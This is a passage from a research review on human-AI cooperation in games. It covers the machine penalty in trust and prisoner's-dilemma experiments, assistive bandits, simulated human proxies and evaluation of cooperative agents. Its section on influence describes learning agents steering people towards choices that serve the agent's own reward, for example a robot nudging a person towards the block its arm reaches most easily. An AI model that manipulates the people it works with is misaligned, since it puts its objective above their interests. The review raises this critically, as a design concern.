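All four differences in the table are statistically significant. In the other four combinations of kitchen and team size, the steering agent had no significant advantage over either rival. Pipeline requires a long chain of steps before the team earns anything, and Sheng and Paleja argue that steering helps most when rewards are this rare. With only ten teams in each condition, the study could have missed smaller benefits elsewhere. It also didn't include an agent like TALENTS, which identifies its partner's type without steering, so the gains may come from better recognition or better training partners rather than from steering.

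### Whose goal the influence serves

In Overcooked, steering people towards a higher score helps everyone by the game's measure, but the score may leave out things people care about, such as choosing their own job. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that their agent can steer only towards patterns its simulated teams discovered, and that these may not include the ones people prefer. Their participants also trusted the machines less than they trusted their human teammates.

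The conflict is clearer in the tag game, where people were trying to escape and RILI led them to places where they were easier to catch. That is fair in tag, but in the tower task, the robot earned a bonus whenever the person chose the block on the far right, which was the easiest for its arm to reach. If that block were awkward for the person, the robot's reward would include no penalty for steering them to it.

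RILI's influence on people emerged because the robot maximised its long-term reward and could predict how people would react; Parekh and Losey did not program it in. Designers may therefore unintentionally build an agent that steers people. They can hardly ban influence altogether, since people respond to whatever a teammate does. A robot that always plays its bricks also influences children, and both sides benefit.

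In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, people did better when the machine steered them than when it stayed still, though worse than when it followed them. Whether an agent steers people matters less than whether its objective includes their interests. Altruistic regret explicitly includes them, and serving them is the only goal of the learner that Isa and colleagues designed. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to restrict the algorithms of machines whose goals differ from people's.

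People may also try to influence the agent. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an older stag hunt experiment in which people took longer over their moves with an adaptive agent than with fixed strategies, possibly because they were trying to guide it towards the stag.

### When people are still finding out what they want

An agent that serves a person's goals has to work out what those goals are, which is difficult if the person is still finding out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) was an early mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a person repeatedly asks a robot for one of several options, such as ways of arranging a desk. The robot can carry out the request or choose something else. The person then sees how good the result is, but the robot sees only the requests.

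If the person knew which option was best and only occasionally requested the wrong one, the robot could choose whatever they had requested most often. This strategy can fail permanently when the person is still learning. An unlucky first result may put them off the better option, so they keep requesting the other one. The robot treats the repeated requests as a preference, and neither of them tries the better option again.

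A person who learns badly alone can still be easy for a robot to help. Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift requests the same option again after a good result and a different one after a bad result, so the robot can infer each result from the next request. In theory, the robot can therefore do as well as the best possible learner that sees every result directly.

Chan and colleagues simulated people who followed different learning rules. Each simulation ran for 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward, depending on what the robot had learned to expect.

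| How the simulated person learns | Robot expects the correct rule | Robot expects epsilon-greedy | Robot expects a person who knows best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (near-optimal) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

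When the robot assumed that a learner already knew what was best, its help did harm in four of the five cases. The exception was the learner following the upper credible limit rule, which researchers have used to model how people behave in such tasks. With real people, the mistake may therefore waste much of the potential benefit without doing harm. Assuming epsilon-greedy learning was safer, since it helped every learner that had room to improve. Because all the learners were simulated, the results show how much a wrong assumption can matter but don't establish which assumption is right.

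In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played six slot machines for 30 rounds with advice from a bandit algorithm. Each person first stated a choice, then saw the algorithm's suggestion and could switch. An algorithm's performance on its own poorly predicted how much it helped. Playing alone, UCB had 23 points of regret and a version that explored less towards the end had 22, but teams with the second version had about 6 points less regret than teams with ordinary UCB.

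People switched to the suggested machine in about 4 per cent of their choices, or roughly once a game. The advice affected them later, by changing which machines they chose in the following rounds. Counting how often people accepted a suggestion on the spot would therefore have missed nearly all of its influence.

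## Do people play the same way against a machine?

Most of the evidence on people's strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from people playing each other. A designer who tunes a learning agent to those strategies may find that people play differently once they know their partner is a machine. Unlike rates measured between people, the response rates of the children who played the brick game already reflect any such difference, because the children could see that their partner was a robot.

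Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, an effect called the machine penalty. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Other experiments have found little or no penalty, particularly when people can talk to the machine or play with it in a group.

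### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines. People might expect a machine to be selfish, or they might expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. Participants recruited online each played one game once, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. On average, the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

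The Trust Game separates the explanations most clearly. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so fear of being exploited cannot explain a defection. The table shows how many participants cooperated in this game and three others.

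| Game and role | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust Game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Participants cooperated less with the AI than with a person, and the difference is statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken and for the second player in the Trust Game. In all four games, they expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. Among those who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with the AI. Greed therefore explains the lower cooperation with the AI better than fear of being exploited does.

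The stag hunt helps to rule out a third explanation, that people want to beat machines. In this version, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100 but finishes 50 points ahead of their partner, and few participants gave up points to finish ahead.

Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the partner took a risk for the participant's sake, with no chance of earning more than by playing safe. Forty-three per cent of participants returned this kindness when it came from a person and 22 per cent when it came from an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported significantly less guilt than those who exploited a person. Brain-imaging studies reviewed in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) found that, in several games, a brain region involved in working out other people's thoughts was active when participants played a person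 but not when they played a machine.

People might hesitate more to exploit a machine if doing so hurt someone. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the Trust Game. But *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found, in an experiment with 1,198 people, that participants reciprocated much more when they knew a human received the machine's earnings than when they knew nobody did. An institution may be too remote to have the same effect as a person. Experiments that don't say who receives the machine's earnings may therefore overstate the penalty a robot would face if its co-workers knew that a colleague shared its losses.

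### Japan and the United States

The penalty also differs between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust Game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the Japanese participants with the earlier American ones. They translated the instructions but otherwise kept the procedure the same.

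| Cooperation | Japan: person / AI | United States: person / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, second player | 66% / 56% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% / 42% | 49% / 36% |

Neither Japanese difference is statistically significant. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less. Participants who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

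The paper's claim that exploitation is absent in Japan is stronger than its evidence supports. In the two games combined, among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61 per cent cooperated with an AI and 69 per cent with a person. The study was too small to rule out a real difference of this size, but it gives good evidence that the gap in the Trust Game is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

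### Telling people that their partner is a bot

None of these games gave the AI a chance to retaliate against a participant who exploited it. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people recruited online play a prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds. Half played with another person and half with S++, the version of S# without messages. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, so they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of being told the partner was a person or a machine.

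People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the bot and 41 per cent with a person. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled the bot's advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whether it had just cooperated or defected, so the label lowered both p and q. Cooperating less probably reduced their earnings, since people who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more.

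Advice did not increase cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants cooperated about as much as those who knew they were playing a bot but received no advice.

People's reluctance to cooperate can also make a learning agent less cooperative. S++ began with an aspiration level equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation. The level fell as it played with people, and fell further when they knew it was a bot. At a lower aspiration level, S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

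Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Trust Collides* that labels also matter with language models. They had 30 people play 50 rounds with each of three partners, described as a person, a rule-based AI and a language model, though all three were GPT-4 Turbo. The label significantly affected most measures of cooperation, but with so few participants the size of the effect is uncertain.

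### Talking to the machine first

Anwar and Georgalos got a different result when people could talk to the machine. Their 234 participants each played seven prisoner's dilemmas, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Two players who both cooperated earned 30 points each, and two who both defected earned 17 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. Three groups knew they were playing with GPT-5.2, and the fourth played with other people.

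| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% |

A single conversation produced almost all the benefit of chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chat added little because GPT-5.2 already opened nearly every game by cooperating and rarely defected first, so the players had little to repair. When people could chat every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. This difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

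The experiment therefore found no machine penalty when people could talk, but it does not isolate the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 96 per cent of opening rounds when it could chat every round, compared with about 83 per cent for people playing each other, so participants may have been responding to a more reliable partner. The benefit of that reliability could have outweighed a machine penalty, just as a sufficiently cooperative bot would have made up for the ten-point penalty in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment. The two groups also played in different laboratories, and people had longer to chat with GPT-5.2.

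No group of people played each other without chat, so the experiment cannot measure the penalty there either. But participants did exploit GPT-5.2 when they could not talk to it. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of those games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those breakdowns. Defecting was usually a bad choice because GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat. Over a game of average length (five rounds), a constant defector earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points against tit-for-tat, while a constant cooperator earns 150.

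### Different strategies behind similar cooperation

Similar rates of cooperation can come from different strategies. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which of six strategies best described each group of people. One of the six is to punish a defection for two rounds and then return to cooperation. The table gives the estimated percentages, which may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
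|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Two-round punishment | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |

When people could chat every round, their most common strategy with another person was tit-for-tat. With GPT-5.2, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, and nobody appeared to use tit-for-tat.

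The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.062). Anwar and Georgalos also explain that tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation are hard to tell apart, because they produce the same moves until someone defects. Only about 16 per cent of the rounds with GPT-5.2 and constant chat came after a defection, so some of the apparent unconditional cooperators may have been conditional cooperators who had no defection to retaliate against.

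Participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, so people's messages don't reliably predict retaliation.

### One machine in a group

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no detectable penalty for the AI label in groups. They put 236 people into groups of three and added one programmed player to each, labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed was worth 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who gave it.

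The programmed player always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before. People's contributions followed the group's previous total and their own previous contribution, whether or not the programmed player was labelled an AI. The researchers had expected people to contribute less when they believed one member was an AI. An equivalence test they added after planning the study put any effect of the label at less than 5 tokens out of 100.

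Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell how much the supposed AI had given. They also could not exploit only the AI, because holding back tokens took them from two other people too. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups with anonymous, combined feedback. People could single out a robot in a workshop where everyone can see what it does.

### When the penalty is largest

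People seem to favour human partners over machines most when they get nothing in return for cooperating. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which artificial and human partners performed equally well. People were less generous towards machines, for example sharing less money when they alone decided how to divide it, and the effect was medium to large. But there was no significant difference in their strategic choices in economic games or in their willingness to rely on a partner when doing so was risky.

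This fits most of the results from the one-shot games. Americans treated the AI worst when they were the second player in the Trust Game, where cooperating is close to giving a gift. First players and stag hunt players, who can gain by cooperating, treated it about as well as they treated a person. The repeated prisoner's dilemma fits less well, since people who believed they were playing a bot cooperated less even though cooperation tended to benefit them.

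People's cooperation also depends on how the machine behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that agents built on language models avoided the penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. A machine that is always generous may therefore get less cooperation than one that requires something in return.

### How these strategies would affect a learner

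GPT-5.2 chose its moves from the conversation and the history of the current game. It did not learn from rewards, and the researchers reset it between games. The programmed players in the other experiments, except S++, followed fixed rules. These studies therefore show how people play. The effects on a bandit or a Q-learner described below are inferences from the payoffs and people's measured choices.

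People who exploit a machine lower p, the chance that they cooperate after seeing it cooperate. Suppose a learning robot is always the first player in the Trust Game. Ending the game earns it 30 points, and trusting the second player earns it 70p on average, so trusting earns more only if p is above 0.43. If Americans treated the robot like a person, it would earn 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points by trusting them. If they cooperated as often as they did with the AI, it would earn only 23.8 points, so it would learn to end the game. In Japan it would earn 39.2 points and would learn to keep trusting people.

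A stag hunt allows a larger drop in people's cooperation with machines before cooperating stops being worthwhile. In Karpus and colleagues' version, cooperating is the better choice if more than half of people cooperate, and 80 per cent did so with the AI. A drop would matter more near the threshold. Suppose 65 per cent of people in some group would play their bricks after seeing another person do so. Playing would earn an average of 3.25 bricks a round, against 3 for keeping them. If the rate were ten percentage points lower for a robot, playing would earn 2.75, and a robot that learned from its rewards would stop playing its bricks.

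Unconditional cooperators are harmless in a stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma that Anwar and Georgalos used, they teach a payoff-maximiser to defect, because defecting against them earns 37 points a round and cooperating earns 30. Constant defection against tit-for-tat averages only 21 points a round over a five-round game. If all partners were either unconditional cooperators or tit-for-tat players, constant defection would earn more than cooperating once the unconditional cooperators made up more than 56 per cent.

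The next table applies this reasoning to the strategies that Anwar and Georgalos estimated. It shows the average points per round an agent would earn with each of three strategies if nobody made mistakes.

| People play as they did with | Agent always cooperates | Agent plays tit-for-tat | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 17.9 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat | 29.3 | 29.6 | 24.3 |
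| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 28.3 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| Another person, chat every round | 28.4 | 29.1 | 23.9 |

An agent that learned from how people play with each other would cooperate. But if those people then treated it as they treated GPT-5.2 with constant chat, it could earn slightly more by always defecting. Fewer than half of them cooperated unconditionally, but many of the others forgave defection quickly, which also makes defecting more profitable. A single chat before the game was better for a learner, because most people then played grim trigger and punished defection severely.

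The result for constant chat is fragile. If 32 per cent of people cooperated unconditionally instead of 40, and the other 8 per cent played grim trigger, cooperating would earn about the same payoff as defecting. That difference is within the 12-point standard error of the 40 per cent estimate. These participants also played with a partner that almost never defected first, so their strategies would probably change if an agent began to exploit them and gave them a reason to retaliate.

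Without chat, 40 per cent of people always defected, so a learner that compared only always cooperating with always defecting would learn to defect. Tit-for-tat would earn more than either, which gives an advantage to agents that have it built in or have enough memory to learn it.

In the group game, an agent would lose tokens by cooperating even if people treated it as they would a person. If it put all 100 tokens into the pot, it would get back 37.5, a loss of 62.5. To break even, its contribution would have to lead the other three players to add about 167 more tokens between them, out of a possible 300. Mutzner and colleagues found that people contributed about the same amount whether the programmed player gave everything or nothing. An agent that maximised its own payoff would therefore learn to give nothing, whether people thought it was a machine or a person.

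## Do simulated partners stand in for real people?

The children who played the brick game were responding to a real robot, but most claims that an agent is robust rest on simulated partners, because they cost little and can play thousands of games overnight. Researchers use three substitutes for people: other agents trained separately (a test called cross-play), human proxies that imitate recorded human play, and, more recently, language models instructed to play as people would.

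Cross-play exposes private conventions well because a separately trained partner doesn't share them. But artificial partners usually act only to maximize the score, and people may not. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play didn't adapt to this preference, and the team produced worthless soups that mixed onions and tomatoes.

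Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ZSC-Eval* that test partners in cross-play may also closely resemble an agent's training partners, giving that agent an unfair advantage.

### How human proxies are made

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the research version of Overcooked and trained neural networks to stand in for its human players. They recorded pairs of people playing online, then discarded games that were too short or that scored no better than one person could have done alone. That left 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. They split each kitchen's games in half and trained a network on each half. Each network takes in 64 facts about the current scene, such as where the nearest onion is, and gives a probability for each of six actions. They used one network as a training partner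 for new agents and the other as the human proxy for testing those agents.

Such a small set of games contains few rare events, and discarding the worst games removed some of the partners an agent would find hardest to work with. The networks also performed badly in situations outside the recordings. Some got stuck walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them act at random after three steps in the same position.

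A single network also has to imitate all the recorded players. If half of them walked clockwise and half anticlockwise, it may learn to waver between the two, which none of them did. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, found it impractical to train a separate model for each person because they could not collect enough gameplay from any one person.

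Unlike people, the proxy also doesn't adapt, because it has no memory of earlier moves. In one small kitchen, for example, agents trained by self-play always carried soup along the same route, even if a person was in the way, and people learned to move aside.

This difference probably affected the results. With the proxy, an agent trained with the other human model did far better than agents trained by self-play. Its advantage was smaller with 60 real people. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the best self-play method in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people worked out how to play with the self-play agents.

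Agents can also learn to play well with a proxy for people rather than with people themselves. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* does not use scores earned with a proxy to judge agents that trained with an imitation of human play, because such agents can easily exploit that measure.

Later proxies are more skilled. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides proxies for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. When pure imitation models played with each other, they scored zero in 11 to 76 per cent of games, depending on the model. Proxies that combined imitation with reinforcement learning scored zero in less than 0.4 per cent. They also played well with the imitation models, which suggests that they had kept human conventions. However, because these proxies almost never fail, they are a poor guide to how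 an agent would cope with people who make serious mistakes.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents a newer imitation method that scored 151.8 with a human proxy in one Overcooked kitchen, compared with 115.8 for ordinary imitation. Both the new model and the proxy are substitutes for real people, so this result doesn't establish that the new model is closer to them.

### The same agents with simulated partners and people

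A better check is to test the same agents with both simulated partners and real people. When Zhang and colleagues did this, cross-environment co-play ranked first in cross-play, with human proxies, and with people.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Their method penalises training partners for getting close to chosen situations, such as standing in a particular place, so the partners have to find other ways to do the task. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of five kitchens. State blocking came first in every kitchen, both with people and with human proxies.

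State blocking also ranked first in cross-play, but cross-play did not predict the order of the other methods well. The table covers six of the seven methods. Its cross-play columns show Kang and colleagues' scores averaged over the kitchens, with and without Asymmetric Advantages. In that kitchen, self-play agents scored almost as well with separately trained partners as with copies of themselves.

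| Training method | Cross-play, all five kitchens | Cross-play, without Asymmetric Advantages | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 225 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 160 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 68 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 132 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 102 | 2.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 108 | 119 | 2.1 |

E3T, which trains an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own moves with random ones, came second with people but fifth in cross-play on either average. State blocking scored more than twice as much as E3T in cross-play, but its games with people had only about 12 per cent more deliveries. Its lead over fictitious co-play grew from 24 per cent in cross-play to more than double with people.

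One likely reason is that each agent's cross-play partners came from its own training method, so when a method produces weak cooks, both the agent and its partner lower the score. In the tests with people, every method had the same partners. Deliveries are a rough measure, though, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Carroll, Zhang and Kang and their colleagues each found that the method they were proposing did best with both simulated partners and people. Kang and colleagues also used cross-play scores to choose their method's settings for each kitchen, so its success with people is better evidence than its success in cross-play. The differences between the two rankings below first place are a reason not to rely on cross-play alone when choosing between existing methods.

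### Partners with human reaction times

Another approach is to give simulated partners some human physical limits. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) does this in a game about landing a spacecraft. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

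Each simulated partner takes an average of 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to act. It then has to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start another action. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. These limits vary from partner to partner within ranges taken mostly from research on human perception and movement.

Simmons and colleagues had 20 beginners fly the spacecraft alone and compared their play with the simulated partners' on 22 features. The constrained partners were a distance of 4.12 from the people and ordinary agents were 7.41 away, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The constrained partners pressed the side thrusters for almost exactly as long as people did. But people varied more than three times as much in how long they fired the main engine, and they took about twice as long to correct a tilt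 (286 milliseconds against 131). Limits on reflexes and perception therefore account for only part of how people differ.

Even so, these partners were harder to work with than conventional ones. Every type of agent got its lowest average score with them. Scores also varied more from partner to partner, with a standard deviation above 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 for groups of partners made by other methods. If people vary as much as the constrained partners do, ordinary cross-play makes agents look more dependable than they are.

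Agents trained with the constrained partners did no better overall than the best alternatives. They averaged 250.8 across all partners, compared with 251.7 for agents trained with a conventional population, 244.4 for fictitious co-play and 227.7 for agents that had learned with a single partner. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with all four types, which will test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people. If they do, people should score about equally with the first three types and worse with the fourth. When the paper appeared in October 2026, the study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place.

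### Language models playing people

Language models can take part in an experiment without any recordings of how people play it, but their choices can be very different from people's. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play a 100-round game from an earlier experiment with people. The people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner, but in only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. Three of the models cooperated in more than 80 per cent of rounds in both conditions, and one of these cooperated in every round. Another cooperated in 28 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 50 per cent when partners changed, the opposite of what people did.

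The comparison is inexact. In the changing-partner condition, people could grow wary after meeting defectors, but the models had no record of how earlier opponents had treated them. The models were also much smaller than leading models.

Newer models can err in the other direction, cooperating less than people do. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models nearly always defected in four social dilemmas without a mechanism, such as repetition or reputation, to support cooperation. In Karpus and colleagues' one-round prisoner's dilemma, about half of participants cooperated with another person. Replacing one language model with another could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether an agent should cooperate.

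Choosing a model whose average matches people's does not solve the problem. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine open models with people in a prisoner's dilemma in which hundreds of players each interacted with their neighbours in a network. Llama 4 came closest to people's overall cooperation rate, so they examined it in more detail. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which players cooperated, followed by the standard deviation between players.

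| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each, fixed | 36.8 ± 17.0 | 29.1 ± 6.9 |
| Two to 16 neighbours, fixed | 40.5 ± 15.8 | 31.4 ± 14.8 |
| Four neighbours each, changing | 29.2 ± 20.9 | 23.8 ± 4.7 |
| Two to 16 neighbours, changing | 32.2 ± 20.9 | 36.1 ± 8.9 |

The simulated players were too alike in every network, though only slightly in the second. Varying the randomness of the model's answers or giving it different personas made little difference. The simulated players also responded differently from people to their neighbours' earlier choices. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a fifth of the players choose at random, some of the rises and falls in cooperation became more realistic, but the simulated players' decision rules still did not match people's.

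For a learning agent, a partner's decision rule matters more than the partner's average rate of play. The children's two response rates at the school, 81 and 36 per cent, average 58.5 per cent. Suppose a language model played its bricks 58.5 per cent of the time, whatever the robot had done. A robot that practised with it would earn 2.93 bricks a round by playing and 3 by keeping, so it would learn to keep. With the real children, the robot would have earned 4.05 bricks a round by always playing.

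### Why an average score hides failures

Even with more realistic partners, researchers would still need to look beyond the average score. If an agent fails badly in one game in 1,000, a study of 100 games has only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a failure, but the agent will fail about ten times in 10,000 games after deployment. For this reason, Knott and colleagues argue that even tests with real people can miss important problems.

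Knott and colleagues borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests to check that a program handles specific difficult cases. Each of their tests puts an Overcooked agent in a situation where the right response is obvious to a person. In one type, a finished soup is on the counter and the agent has to deliver it. In another, the agent is blocking its partner's path and has to move aside. The hardest type requires memory, because the agent has to notice that its partner has stopped moving or is acting at random, and then take over the partner's jobs. They ran each test from different starting positions and counted how often the agent succeeded.

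None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-designed planning program scored 86 per cent on unusual kitchen situations, 95 per cent on partner behaviour and 75 per cent on the tests that required memory. The trained agents date from 2021 and each was trained for a single kitchen, so these results don't show how newer agents would do.

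The tests also changed which training methods looked best. When Knott and colleagues had training games begin from situations that had come up in play between people, the agents generally passed more tests. But their average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so a designer who looked only at that average would have rejected the change.

Wang and colleagues later automated part of this work. They give simulated partners extra points or penalties for particular events, which creates habits such as avoiding a certain job. The partners still earn the normal game reward, so they gain nothing by sabotaging the task. The method then selects partners that require different responses from the agent, because two people can behave differently and still need the same help.

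Wang and colleagues also compare an agent's score with that of another agent trained specifically for the same partner. Suppose an agent scores 36 with a slow partner and 100 with a fast one, while the specially trained agents score 40 and 200. The agent reaches 90 per cent of the specially trained agent's score with the slow partner but only 50 per cent with the fast one, so it does relatively better with the slow partner despite its lower raw score. Wang and colleagues report that the results of their evaluation were consistent with a test on people in Overcooked.

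### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test needs real people who know they are playing with a machine, because knowing this can change how they play. It also needs people with varied strategies, which recruiting more participants does not guarantee. Researchers could encourage participants to use different strategies, as Pedersen and Crandall did, or first measure people's habits by having a scripted agent cooperate in some rounds and defect in others. Measuring habits would take several rounds per person, whereas the school experiment recorded only one choice per child.

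The results should include the worst cases as well as the average. In a study with 40 participants, the lowest-scoring tenth is four people, too few to show much about how an agent does with its worst partners. A low score may also reflect a person's inexperience rather than a fault in the agent. Having each person play with several agents helps to tell these apart, as would an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' comparison with what is achievable. Unit tests can cover situations too rare to come up in the study. In games where interests conflict, the results should also include what people earned, because an agent can score well by exploiting them.

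The partners should also change during the test. One person could take over from another without any signal to the agent, as artificial players did in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. The same people should return for several sessions, so researchers can see whether cooperation improves or breaks down as they get to know the agent. Kang and colleagues' participants played only five one-minute games, each in a different kitchen, with each type of agent, which gave them little time to learn its habits or find ways to exploit it.

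## Putting learning robots into teams

Few researchers have tested learning robots with people outside simulations, and most of their studies were short or had only a few participants. They are still the most relevant evidence for deciding how much a robot should learn from the people around it and how many of its mistakes those people should have to bear.

### A robot that sees half the results

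In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021), people stacked burgers with a robot. The person put either the patty or the cheese on the bottom bun. The robot chose tomato or lettuce for the next layer without knowing the person's choice. The person saw every result, but the robot detected only half of the satisfied customers and counted the other half as dissatisfied. Both aimed to satisfy as many customers as possible, so this was a common-reward task.

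If both partners saw every result, ordinary UCB would work. Both would have the same figures, aim for the same burger and add the right layer. When their figures differ, they can aim for different burgers. Suppose the robot's totals (average reward plus exploration bonus) are these invented ones:

| | Robot adds tomato | Robot adds lettuce |
|---|---|---|
| Person starts with patty | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Person starts with cheese | 0.2 | 0.6 |

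Ordinary UCB aims for the highest total, so the robot adds lettuce and relies on the person to choose cheese. If the person keeps choosing patty, nobody makes the burger with cheese and lettuce, so its total stays at 0.6 and the robot keeps adding lettuce.

The partner-aware version predicts the person's choice by drawing at random from their recent choices (the last two in this experiment). It then compares only the burgers that fit the prediction. If the person has just chosen patty twice, it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and adds tomato. The robot thus follows the person, who has better information.

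Fifty-eight people each made 20 burgers with each version. They averaged 13.5 satisfied customers with the partner-aware robot and 12.7 with ordinary UCB. Regret was also lower with the partner-aware robot, at 2.7 compared with 3.6. Both differences are statistically significant. Only five participants worked with the physical robot; the rest took part online because of the pandemic. In a longer online game with slot machines, 23 of 24 people had lower regret with the partner-aware version, and earnings were about 6 per cent higher.

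The participant's background mattered at least as much as the algorithm. The 19 AI researchers had an average regret of 2.8 with ordinary UCB, while the other 39 participants averaged 3.1 even with the partner-aware version. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that regret grows only logarithmically when both partners follow their method, but people don't follow it. With a simulated partner that chose more like people do, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

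### Robots that learn one person's habits

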